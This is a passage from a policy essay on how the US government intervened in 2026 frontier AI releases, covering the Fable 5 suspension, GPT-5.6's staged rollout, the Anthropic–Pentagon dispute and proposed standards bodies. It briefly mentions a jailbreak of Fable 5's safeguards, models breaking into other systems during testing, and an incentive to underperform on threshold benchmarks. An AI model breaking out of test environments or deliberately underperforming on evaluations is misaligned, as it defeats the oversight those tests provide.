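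Patel wants the rule to cover the whole industry, but an American law would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek in China. Those companies could train on the public model's answers during the 90 days, while its American developer was barred from using it to build anything better. Making the model refuse questions about AI research would not prevent this, because ordinary answers about code or mathematics are also useful for training.

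The rule would also have changed Anthropic's timetable. The company released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September, 84 days later, that Fable 5.1 was on sale. If an update of that size counts as a successor, the rule would have barred Fable 5 from any part in building it, even without the interruption in June. If it doesn't, a developer could avoid the rule by calling each new model an update. Either way, an inspector would need to know which model had written the code and run the experiments inside the company.

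## Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: the US government enters release decisions

Patel's rule would need a government to enforce it. When he proposed it, the US government had already intervened in two releases. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Both actions came within four weeks of an executive order in which the government claimed no power to license AI models.

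The White House had promised to leave AI developers alone, but changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. In early May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

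### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, after officials in his administration had argued for weeks over how strict the testing should be and whether to require it. In an earlier draft, the administration asked developers for 90 days of access to new models before release, but the final version reduced this to up to 30 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

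*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) deals mostly with cybersecurity. The order's part on frontier models gave officials 60 days to set up two things, one of which is a classified set of tests of hacking ability. A model that scores above a threshold on these tests counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers, the head of CISA and others. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would fall outside the definition.

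The other is a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access, so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order does not limit how long they may have it before the public does. A model that reached the government on 1 September could go to partners on 1 October and to the public in December and still comply with the order. The third provision also gives officials a part in choosing the partners, whereas Anthropic had chosen Glasswing's first partners itself.

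Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and a later clause preserves the powers departments already have under other laws, such as the Commerce Department's power to control exports. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue the government for ignoring the clause.

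### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department used its export powers ten days later. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, warned that developers and their customers might now need ways to check each user's nationality. Because few online services have such checks, and even an American company with an account would have had to find out which of its employees were citizens, the ban on foreigners in effect applied to everyone. Anthropic's weaker models, including Opus 4.8,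 stayed available.

The government's letter did not explain its concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration and made several objections:

- The technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, all of them already known.
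- Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any trick.
- The US government, the British AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.
- If a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a frontier model.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 matters most, because withdrawing Fable 5 protects nobody if a weaker model will do the same thing for anyone who asks. But Anthropic was judging evidence about its own product, and officials may have known of techniques they had not shown the company. The government published nothing that would let an outsider tell whether Anthropic or the officials were right.

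*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported divided reactions. Some people saw the government's action as a further attempt to punish Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to the company or an extreme view of national security. The security researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic, arguing that Anthropic had described its products as munitions so often that a government had finally believed it. Anthropic had also asked for a law letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process, but the government exercised that power without such a process.

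The government relaxed the ban in two steps. On 26 June a Commerce Department letter allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but left Fable 5 blocked, according to Fortune (2026). DW described the partners as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. Mythos 5 is the version without Fable's safeguards against hacking requests. Officials may have allowed it first because they cared more about who was using the model than about how well its filters worked, since a few known companies are much easier to watch than the general public.

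On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. AI researchers usually use that word differently, for whether a model does what its developer or user intends. According to a letter that Reuters saw and DW summarised, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Other developers could not tell from this promise how strong their own safeguards needed to be.

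The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* said the conditions appeared to be what Anthropic had to accept to bring the model back online. It also said the politics of the reversal were unclear, including how much the government had worried about American competitiveness.

### GPT-5.6 and its first twenty customers

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to begin with a small group of partners instead. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman discussed the model with Lutnick two days before the planned release. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure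 every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

The same source said the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI's results partly support this. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploit writing while using about a third as many output tokens. But OpenAI placed Sol below the highest danger level in its safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own.

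About 20 companies took part in the preview, but accounts of how they got in differ. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) also reported that customers needed clearance first. OpenAI's announcement said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. If clearance was required, officials could have kept a company out by doing nothing, whereas if OpenAI only sent them a list, the preview would have gone ahead without a response.

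OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from businesses, security teams and partners abroad. It accepted the preview as the quickest way to a broad release.

CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". The general release followed on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told CNBC there had been a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the weeks before, and that OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

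The White House rejected this description entirely. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases.

Neither intervention followed the procedure in the June order, because that procedure did not yet exist. The order makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models need special treatment. In practice, two White House offices made the request to OpenAI, a Commerce Department centre ran the tests, and the Commerce Secretary dealt with the chief executive. In mid-June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the administration's approach as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

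### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

The order also addressed the backlog of unrepaired flaws that Glasswing had exposed. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, known as Gold Eagle, with the NSA, CISA and any AI developers and infrastructure operators that wanted to join. Gold Eagle's job is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm reported flaws, prioritize repairs and help distribute them.

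Suppose three companies use three different models to scan the same open-source program. Without coordination, the volunteers who maintain it might receive three reports of the same flaw, mixed in with false alarms. A clearinghouse could check the reports, combine them and send the volunteers one confirmed report. It could also tell a company that another had already scanned the program, so the company could scan a different one.

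Such a body would also hold a list of unrepaired flaws in important software. That list would be valuable to thieves and to the NSA, which uses software flaws to spy on foreign targets. The order does not explain how the NSA should handle this conflict of interest. Private members could also gain an advantage by learning of flaws before their competitors.

Under a separate provision, CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Developers would seldom choose such organisations as their first partners.

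On 3 August, two days after the order's deadline, the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework for testing models. It did not release the document, the measures it would use or the date companies would start following it, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still secret when CBS News reported on it on 10 September, and several senators had written to the administration to ask for details.

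Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on known questions, and attackers could learn what the government considers possible. But the White House could publish the procedure, including how long testing takes, who makes the decision and what a developer can do if it disagrees, without revealing any test questions. Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1 by 1 September, and its customers could not tell from any published rule whether the government should have tested that model first.

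At the end of September Trump turned to a different instrument. He and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of what a model can do and how it behaves, in training as well as in use;
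- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord covers more than the June order, including biological and chemical risks and models that break into other systems during testing, a problem that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reported. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. But it creates no legal duty, and the auditor reports to the company's board, so the government gets no new way to check whether a company has kept its commitments.

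### Who directs the government's testers

CAISI tested GPT-5.6, but the June order does not name the centre and gives the decision on covered models to the NSA. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the administration implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the report and described a White House fight over who should review models and how much the public should see. The centre's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute still came out after that.

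In November the Associated Press found that the centre was weak and had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of his appointment in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the AP story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about this.

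Critics quoted in the article worry that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget is now $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

That difference makes it important who tests first. The British institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Under the June order, American agencies may have a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it, and it is unclear whether a foreign government's institute counts as one. If American agencies insist on going first, the better-funded British testers would get the model later and have less time before its release. Britain would also depend on a decision in Washington for early warning about a model that its own citizens will use. However, a developer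 answering to two governments at once may get conflicting instructions, and an agreed testing sequence would avoid that.

The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence because Trump ordered agencies in September to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the change. In October, Trump created a four-member "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton to coordinate federal work on AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. Developers may have to satisfy this group as well.

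In December 2026, the government's formal role in releases rests on a voluntary order, a framework it finished in secret and an accord it cannot enforce. Its strongest power is still the one the Commerce Department used in June. Members of Congress have proposed replacements. One bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let federal authorities halt a model. Another, from six House members of both parties, would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

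### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step does. Officials set the standards a model must meet, decide who may use it early and determine when the public can have it. The suspension of Fable 5 then served as a threat to every other developer, and two weeks later OpenAI did what the government asked.

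The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants the executive branch to have a clear, temporary power to restrict a model. But it objects to a president using that power in secret. In one of its examples, officials could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. In another, a president could delay one company's model while allowing the release of one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The think tank has no evidence that either has happened, but it argues that nobody outside would know if it had. It therefore asks Congress for compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly the right to overrule a restriction.

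The White House has replied that testing and meetings are voluntary and that the June order rules out compulsory licensing. This is accurate about the framework but omits the directive of 12 June, which Anthropic had no choice about. The order also does less than the White House official claimed, since it only declines to authorise licensing under one section and does not change the export laws.

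The reply also doesn't explain OpenAI's behaviour very well. OpenAI had a finished model, a public launch planned and competitors to worry about. It said in its own announcement that it disliked the preview, but it still waited. It had just watched the government take its main rival's best product off the market, so it would reasonably treat a government request as more than a request.

But the licensing argument also has gaps. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so the suspension does not look like a penalty for refusing to be tested. According to the source who spoke to Axios, OpenAI had also begun working with officials on GPT-5.6 before the suspension, which means fear of the same treatment cannot explain why that cooperation began. Even without pressure, companies have reasons to want government testers, who may know about threats that a developer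 has not seen.

An applicant for a real licence can usually read the criteria, expect a decision by some date, appeal against a refusal and rely on an approval. Anthropic and OpenAI did not get these protections. Government testers examined Fable 5 for weeks, but Anthropic still lost the model three days after releasing it. The term "de facto licensing" conveys how much control officials had over the two releases, but it makes the system sound more orderly than it was. A published licensing law with reasonable tests could have left both companies with more freedom.

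### What the delays cost

The two interventions differed in form more than in length:

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's method | Export-control directive | Request |
| Timing | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Customers with access in the meantime | None at first, then chosen partners for Mythos 5 | About 20 companies |
| Public's wait | 19 days | 13 days |

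Neither wait was long compared with American developers' lead. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at four months in early 2026. Thirteen days is about a tenth of that, the 30 days in the June order would be a quarter, and the 90 days in the earlier draft would have been three quarters, not counting any time for partners.

These fractions overstate the damage, because a developer can run its own safety tests and keep building its next model while the government runs other tests. The developer does lose revenue and customers' patience. Anthropic's loss was worse because its customers had already started using Fable 5 and had to move their work to something else, while OpenAI's customers only had to wait for a new model.

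The suspension also gave Anthropic's competitors an advantage unrelated to the quality of their models, since GPT-5.5 remained on sale throughout. According to Axios's source, officials intervened in GPT-5.6 because of how capable it was. A company with the most capable model could therefore lose cautious buyers to a slightly weaker model that is less likely to be withdrawn.

### Early access and friends in Washington

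Around 20 companies had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before their competitors could buy it. That is a minor advantage for most businesses, but it could be valuable to a security company whose customers want to know which flaws the new model can find. The partners that got Mythos 5 on 26 June also had a head start over everyone waiting for Fable 5, although Fable 5 returned only five days later.

Joint selection of companies for early access could improve on a developer's own choice. Officials may know which water company or hospital system is most exposed, and they have no reason to favour a developer's investors, but they may have political reasons to favour somebody else. Under the June order, early access is meant to protect critical infrastructure, but the order sets no criteria for choosing between companies and gives rejected companies no way to appeal.

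Knowledge of the process may be the more lasting advantage. OpenAI could keep technical staff in Washington until the testing ended, and Altman could speak directly to two cabinet secretaries. Anthropic's representatives spent much of June travelling there to argue their case, according to The Next Web. A start-up with 50 employees could do none of this. It could ask the government whether its model counted as covered, but it could not read the framework to find out what would happen next. Most start-ups will not face this problem because their models are not good enough at hacking to cross the threshold. The burden would fall on the rare newcomer that had almost caught up with the leaders and was most likely to threaten them.

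The framework reportedly exempts lower-cost open models. Such an exemption would spare many small developers and universities, and the US government cannot make Chinese developers wait anyway. But it would leave out models that anyone can download and that can't be recalled afterwards. If the threshold for hacking ability is sensible, a cheap open model that crosses it should get at least as much testing as an expensive closed one.

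Informal access to officials also lets companies complain about each other. Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A suspension would cost Amazon money as an investor in Anthropic and a reseller of Claude, but Amazon also develops competing models. Its concerns may have been sincere, and a company that hosts a model is well placed to notice problems. However, when a complaint is made privately, the accused company may never see it and so cannot answer it. A published process could require the government to check a competitor's evidence independently before acting on it.

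Large developers can bear government control over releases more easily than small ones, but they did not direct it in June, so these events do not fit a simple account of regulatory capture. Anthropic had argued for government power over releases and then became the first company to suffer from it. OpenAI had worked closely with officials but still had to postpone its launch.

### Customers outside the United States

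The directive did not distinguish allies from adversaries, so it shut out a British bank as completely as a Chinese one. Ball wrote on X that the policy made little sense from an administration willing to sell advanced AI chips to China. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the directive would persuade Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home, according to Kahn.

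A German insurance company that uses both Anthropic and OpenAI in case it loses one supplier could still lose access to them, because the same department in Washington can cut off both. Buying through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud does not help, since those companies must follow the same export rules. To protect itself, the insurer would need a European model or an open-weight one running on its own machines, such as Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched two weeks after Fable 5 came back.

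There is little sign so far that many foreign customers left. Anthropic's revenue still grew quickly in the quarter that began on the day Fable 5 returned. But that figure combines foreign and American customers, and large companies often need more than three months to change a supplier. Kahn thought the government's action might also make investors doubt whether Anthropic could stay at the frontier. The company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing shortly before the directive, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion.

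A foreign customer's risk depends more on whether the June suspension could happen again than on how long it lasted. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on two models but kept the power to impose them on future models, and it has not published criteria that customers could use to predict when it might do so.

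## Anthropic and the Pentagon: whose usage rules apply

The US government also buys AI models and, like any large customer, can press suppliers for better terms. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, and the government responded by declaring the company a risk to national security.

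### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 reached an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. Military users had their own version, Claude Gov, with a looser usage policy than the one for other customers. This policy allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

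That autumn the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and its chief executive said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve reliability. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law had not anticipated AI. For example, an agency might lawfully buy records about millions of people, but until recently it would have needed a huge number of analysts to read them.

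The Pentagon said it wanted to do neither. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a spokesman who called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and disclaimed any interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides were therefore arguing about who decides. Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Anthropic replied that it had never wanted a part in operational decisions and that its limits concerned broad areas of use. But a broad limit can interfere with an operation if a commander urgently needs an exception and only the supplier can grant it.

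### The January memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made the demand department-wide policy. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. It also told them to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military work.

Another instruction makes suppliers easier to replace. Managers must build AI systems from modular parts and document the connections well enough for another company to add its product without the main contractor's help. Nadella recommends much the same design to businesses, but the Pentagon can use it to avoid a supplier's usage policy as well as its prices.

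Under the memorandum, another main criterion for buying a new model is whether the military can deploy it within 30 days of its public release. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", which is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's position on weapons.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

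### What the designation does

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a company's products without following the usual procedure for barring a contractor. Hegseth used two laws, which is why the case went to two courts, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The older law, section 3252, covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 applies across federal procurement, and challenges under it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

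Suppose a contractor builds Claude into an intelligence system for the army and also uses it to write marketing copy. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon require the contractor to remove Claude from the intelligence system, but not to stop using it for marketing. On 27 February, Hegseth publicly announced a much broader ban, forbidding any company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon, Google and Microsoft from renting Anthropic the computers that run Claude. The same day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out.

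The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026.

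Anthropic made those forecasts while asking a court for help, and an injunction suspended most of the measures after a month. The company's total revenue kept growing. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of the $65 billion in annualised revenue that SemiAnalysis estimated that summer. The larger threat was that companies with government contracts would drop Claude everywhere to be safe. After the government won in the appeals court in September, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider this.

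### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand.

Much of her evidence came from the government's own statements. In his four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also did not act as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use a law meant for essential suppliers. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials later worked with Anthropic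 on Mythos.

Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government did not dispute this, but argued that a future version might contain a hidden change. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. She also accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, so her ruling does not require it to buy Claude. The government planned to appeal, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

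### The appeals court's decision

The Washington court was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports the court's reasoning that a limited financial risk to one company mattered less than judicial interference with military technology during a war. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the May hearing the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

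On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, but the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that such manipulation requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority also thought Hegseth could exclude Claude entirely instead of examining every contractor's use of it.

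Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate and deceptive subversion, because the law lists it beside words such as "sabotage", but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Since the two laws define the risk differently, the courts could reach different results without contradicting each other, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. The majority thought Hegseth excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and Lin thought he punished it for speaking out. Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years without being penalised, which the government could cite in support of the majority's view. But Anthropic's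 contract had also contained the same two limits for years, and officials raised the supply-chain threat only after the dispute became public.

Henderson's warning is hard to dismiss, because every developer shapes its model's behaviour through training. If that counts as manipulation whatever the motive, the government could probably make a similar case against any developer that refuses an important term. The January memorandum adds to the problem, because the faster the military installs new models, the less time it has to test them and the more it depends on their developers' latest training decisions.

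On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The majority had held that any such error was harmless because Anthropic later responded and Hegseth rejected its arguments. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November, and news outlets had reported no decision by early December. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until the court acts.

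### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes part of the contract and says the contract has stronger safeguards than Anthropic's. It lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

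| | Terms Anthropic sought | Terms OpenAI accepted |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
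| Technical control | None over Claude Gov once installed | OpenAI runs the model in a cloud with its own filters |

On weapons, OpenAI's contract gives the government more freedom. Its weapons clause does not forbid using OpenAI's model in a weapon that Pentagon policy allows to act without human control. OpenAI says the contract keeps today's standards in force even if the rules change later. The published text gives a date for one Pentagon directive, on testing autonomous weapons, but not for the "Department policy" that determines when a human must be in control. The missing date could soon matter because in June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

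The surveillance terms are closer to Anthropic's. On 2 March the two sides added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including by using personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. But the ban covers only intentional surveillance, while Anthropic had also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

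OpenAI has the stronger case on enforcement. Its filters can detect or block a prohibited request, and its engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. It also says that keeping the model in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model on the device. That is less certain, since a weapon with a reliable data link could take instructions from a remote model. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, for which he later apologised.

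These terms are also hard to reconcile with the government's case against Anthropic. The government feared a supplier that could interfere with its model, but it let OpenAI keep control of filters that OpenAI can update at any time. Anthropic had no such access to Claude Gov. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more because OpenAI had agreed to the "all lawful purposes" clause. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

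### Who should decide

The democratic argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. A military that relies on a supplier also needs to know in advance what the product will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential vendor keeps control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to choose a different supplier, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to one, but it is a much weaker reason to punish the supplier's other business. The legal publication Lawfare took a similar view when Hegseth announced the designation. It accepted that Claude raised some concerns about supplier reliability but concluded that Hegseth had exceeded his legal powers.

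Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. A developer knows from testing where its model fails, and military commanders have good reason to listen to it. How much the government may learn about its citizens is a political question on which Anthropic has no special authority. Anthropic has the right to refuse to help, but its refusal doesn't bind anyone else. If existing law fails to cover AI surveillance, Congress is the right body to change it.

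### Whether the buyer can choose the weakest limits

Competition among developers can weaken a safety rule that a customer dislikes. Suppose each of four developers has a 70% chance of refusing a particular use, and they decide independently. The chance that all four refuse is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the buyer has about a 76% chance of finding a willing supplier, compared with 30% if there were only one developer. The buyer's real odds may be even better, because a developer that expects a rival to accept has less reason to refuse.

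Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors shows that he understood this advantage. But the Pentagon still accepted some limits from OpenAI, which kept its filters and obtained extra language on surveillance within days. OpenAI also asked the government to offer the same terms to every developer, which could have set a common minimum.

Model quality gave Anthropic some bargaining power. The Pentagon kept negotiating after it designated the company, and the NSA wanted Mythos despite the dispute. But several developers had models good enough for most of the Pentagon's work, and Claude's advantages were not enough to make the Pentagon accept two exceptions. A developer far ahead of its competitors could probably insist on more.

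Open-weight models would weaken suppliers' limits further. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government that holds a model's weights no longer depends on the developer's policy. Grogan also makes the broader claim that large-scale training no longer gives developers a lasting advantage. That claim has held up poorly, but the argument about weights does not depend on it. A government could accept a somewhat weaker model in exchange for complete control. A law against a particular use would still apply, but a supplier's usage policy would be much harder to enforce.

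## A standards body run by the developers, and the EU's code of practice

If every frontier developer had to follow the same safety standard, a customer such as the Pentagon could not get weaker limits by switching developers. In the second half of 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made plans to write such a standard themselves. All three had already signed one such standard, the EU's code of practice, which independent experts drafted.

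### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the first detailed proposal on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It calls for an American standards body under federal oversight. AI companies would provide most of the body's funding, because it would have to hire leading researchers and pay for a lot of computing. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

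The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release, the same limit as in Trump's June order. The tests would cover skill at hacking and biology, attempts to get round safeguards, and signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

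Benchmarks would then determine which developers are regulated as well as which are ahead, so a developer just below the threshold would have a reason to score badly. Hassabis expects the companies to help write the early tests and the standards body to develop secret ones later. Secret tests make it harder to train a model to pass, but they do less to stop a developer from submitting a weakened version.

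### How FINRA works

Hassabis's example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that polices more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Most of its power over them comes from federal law.
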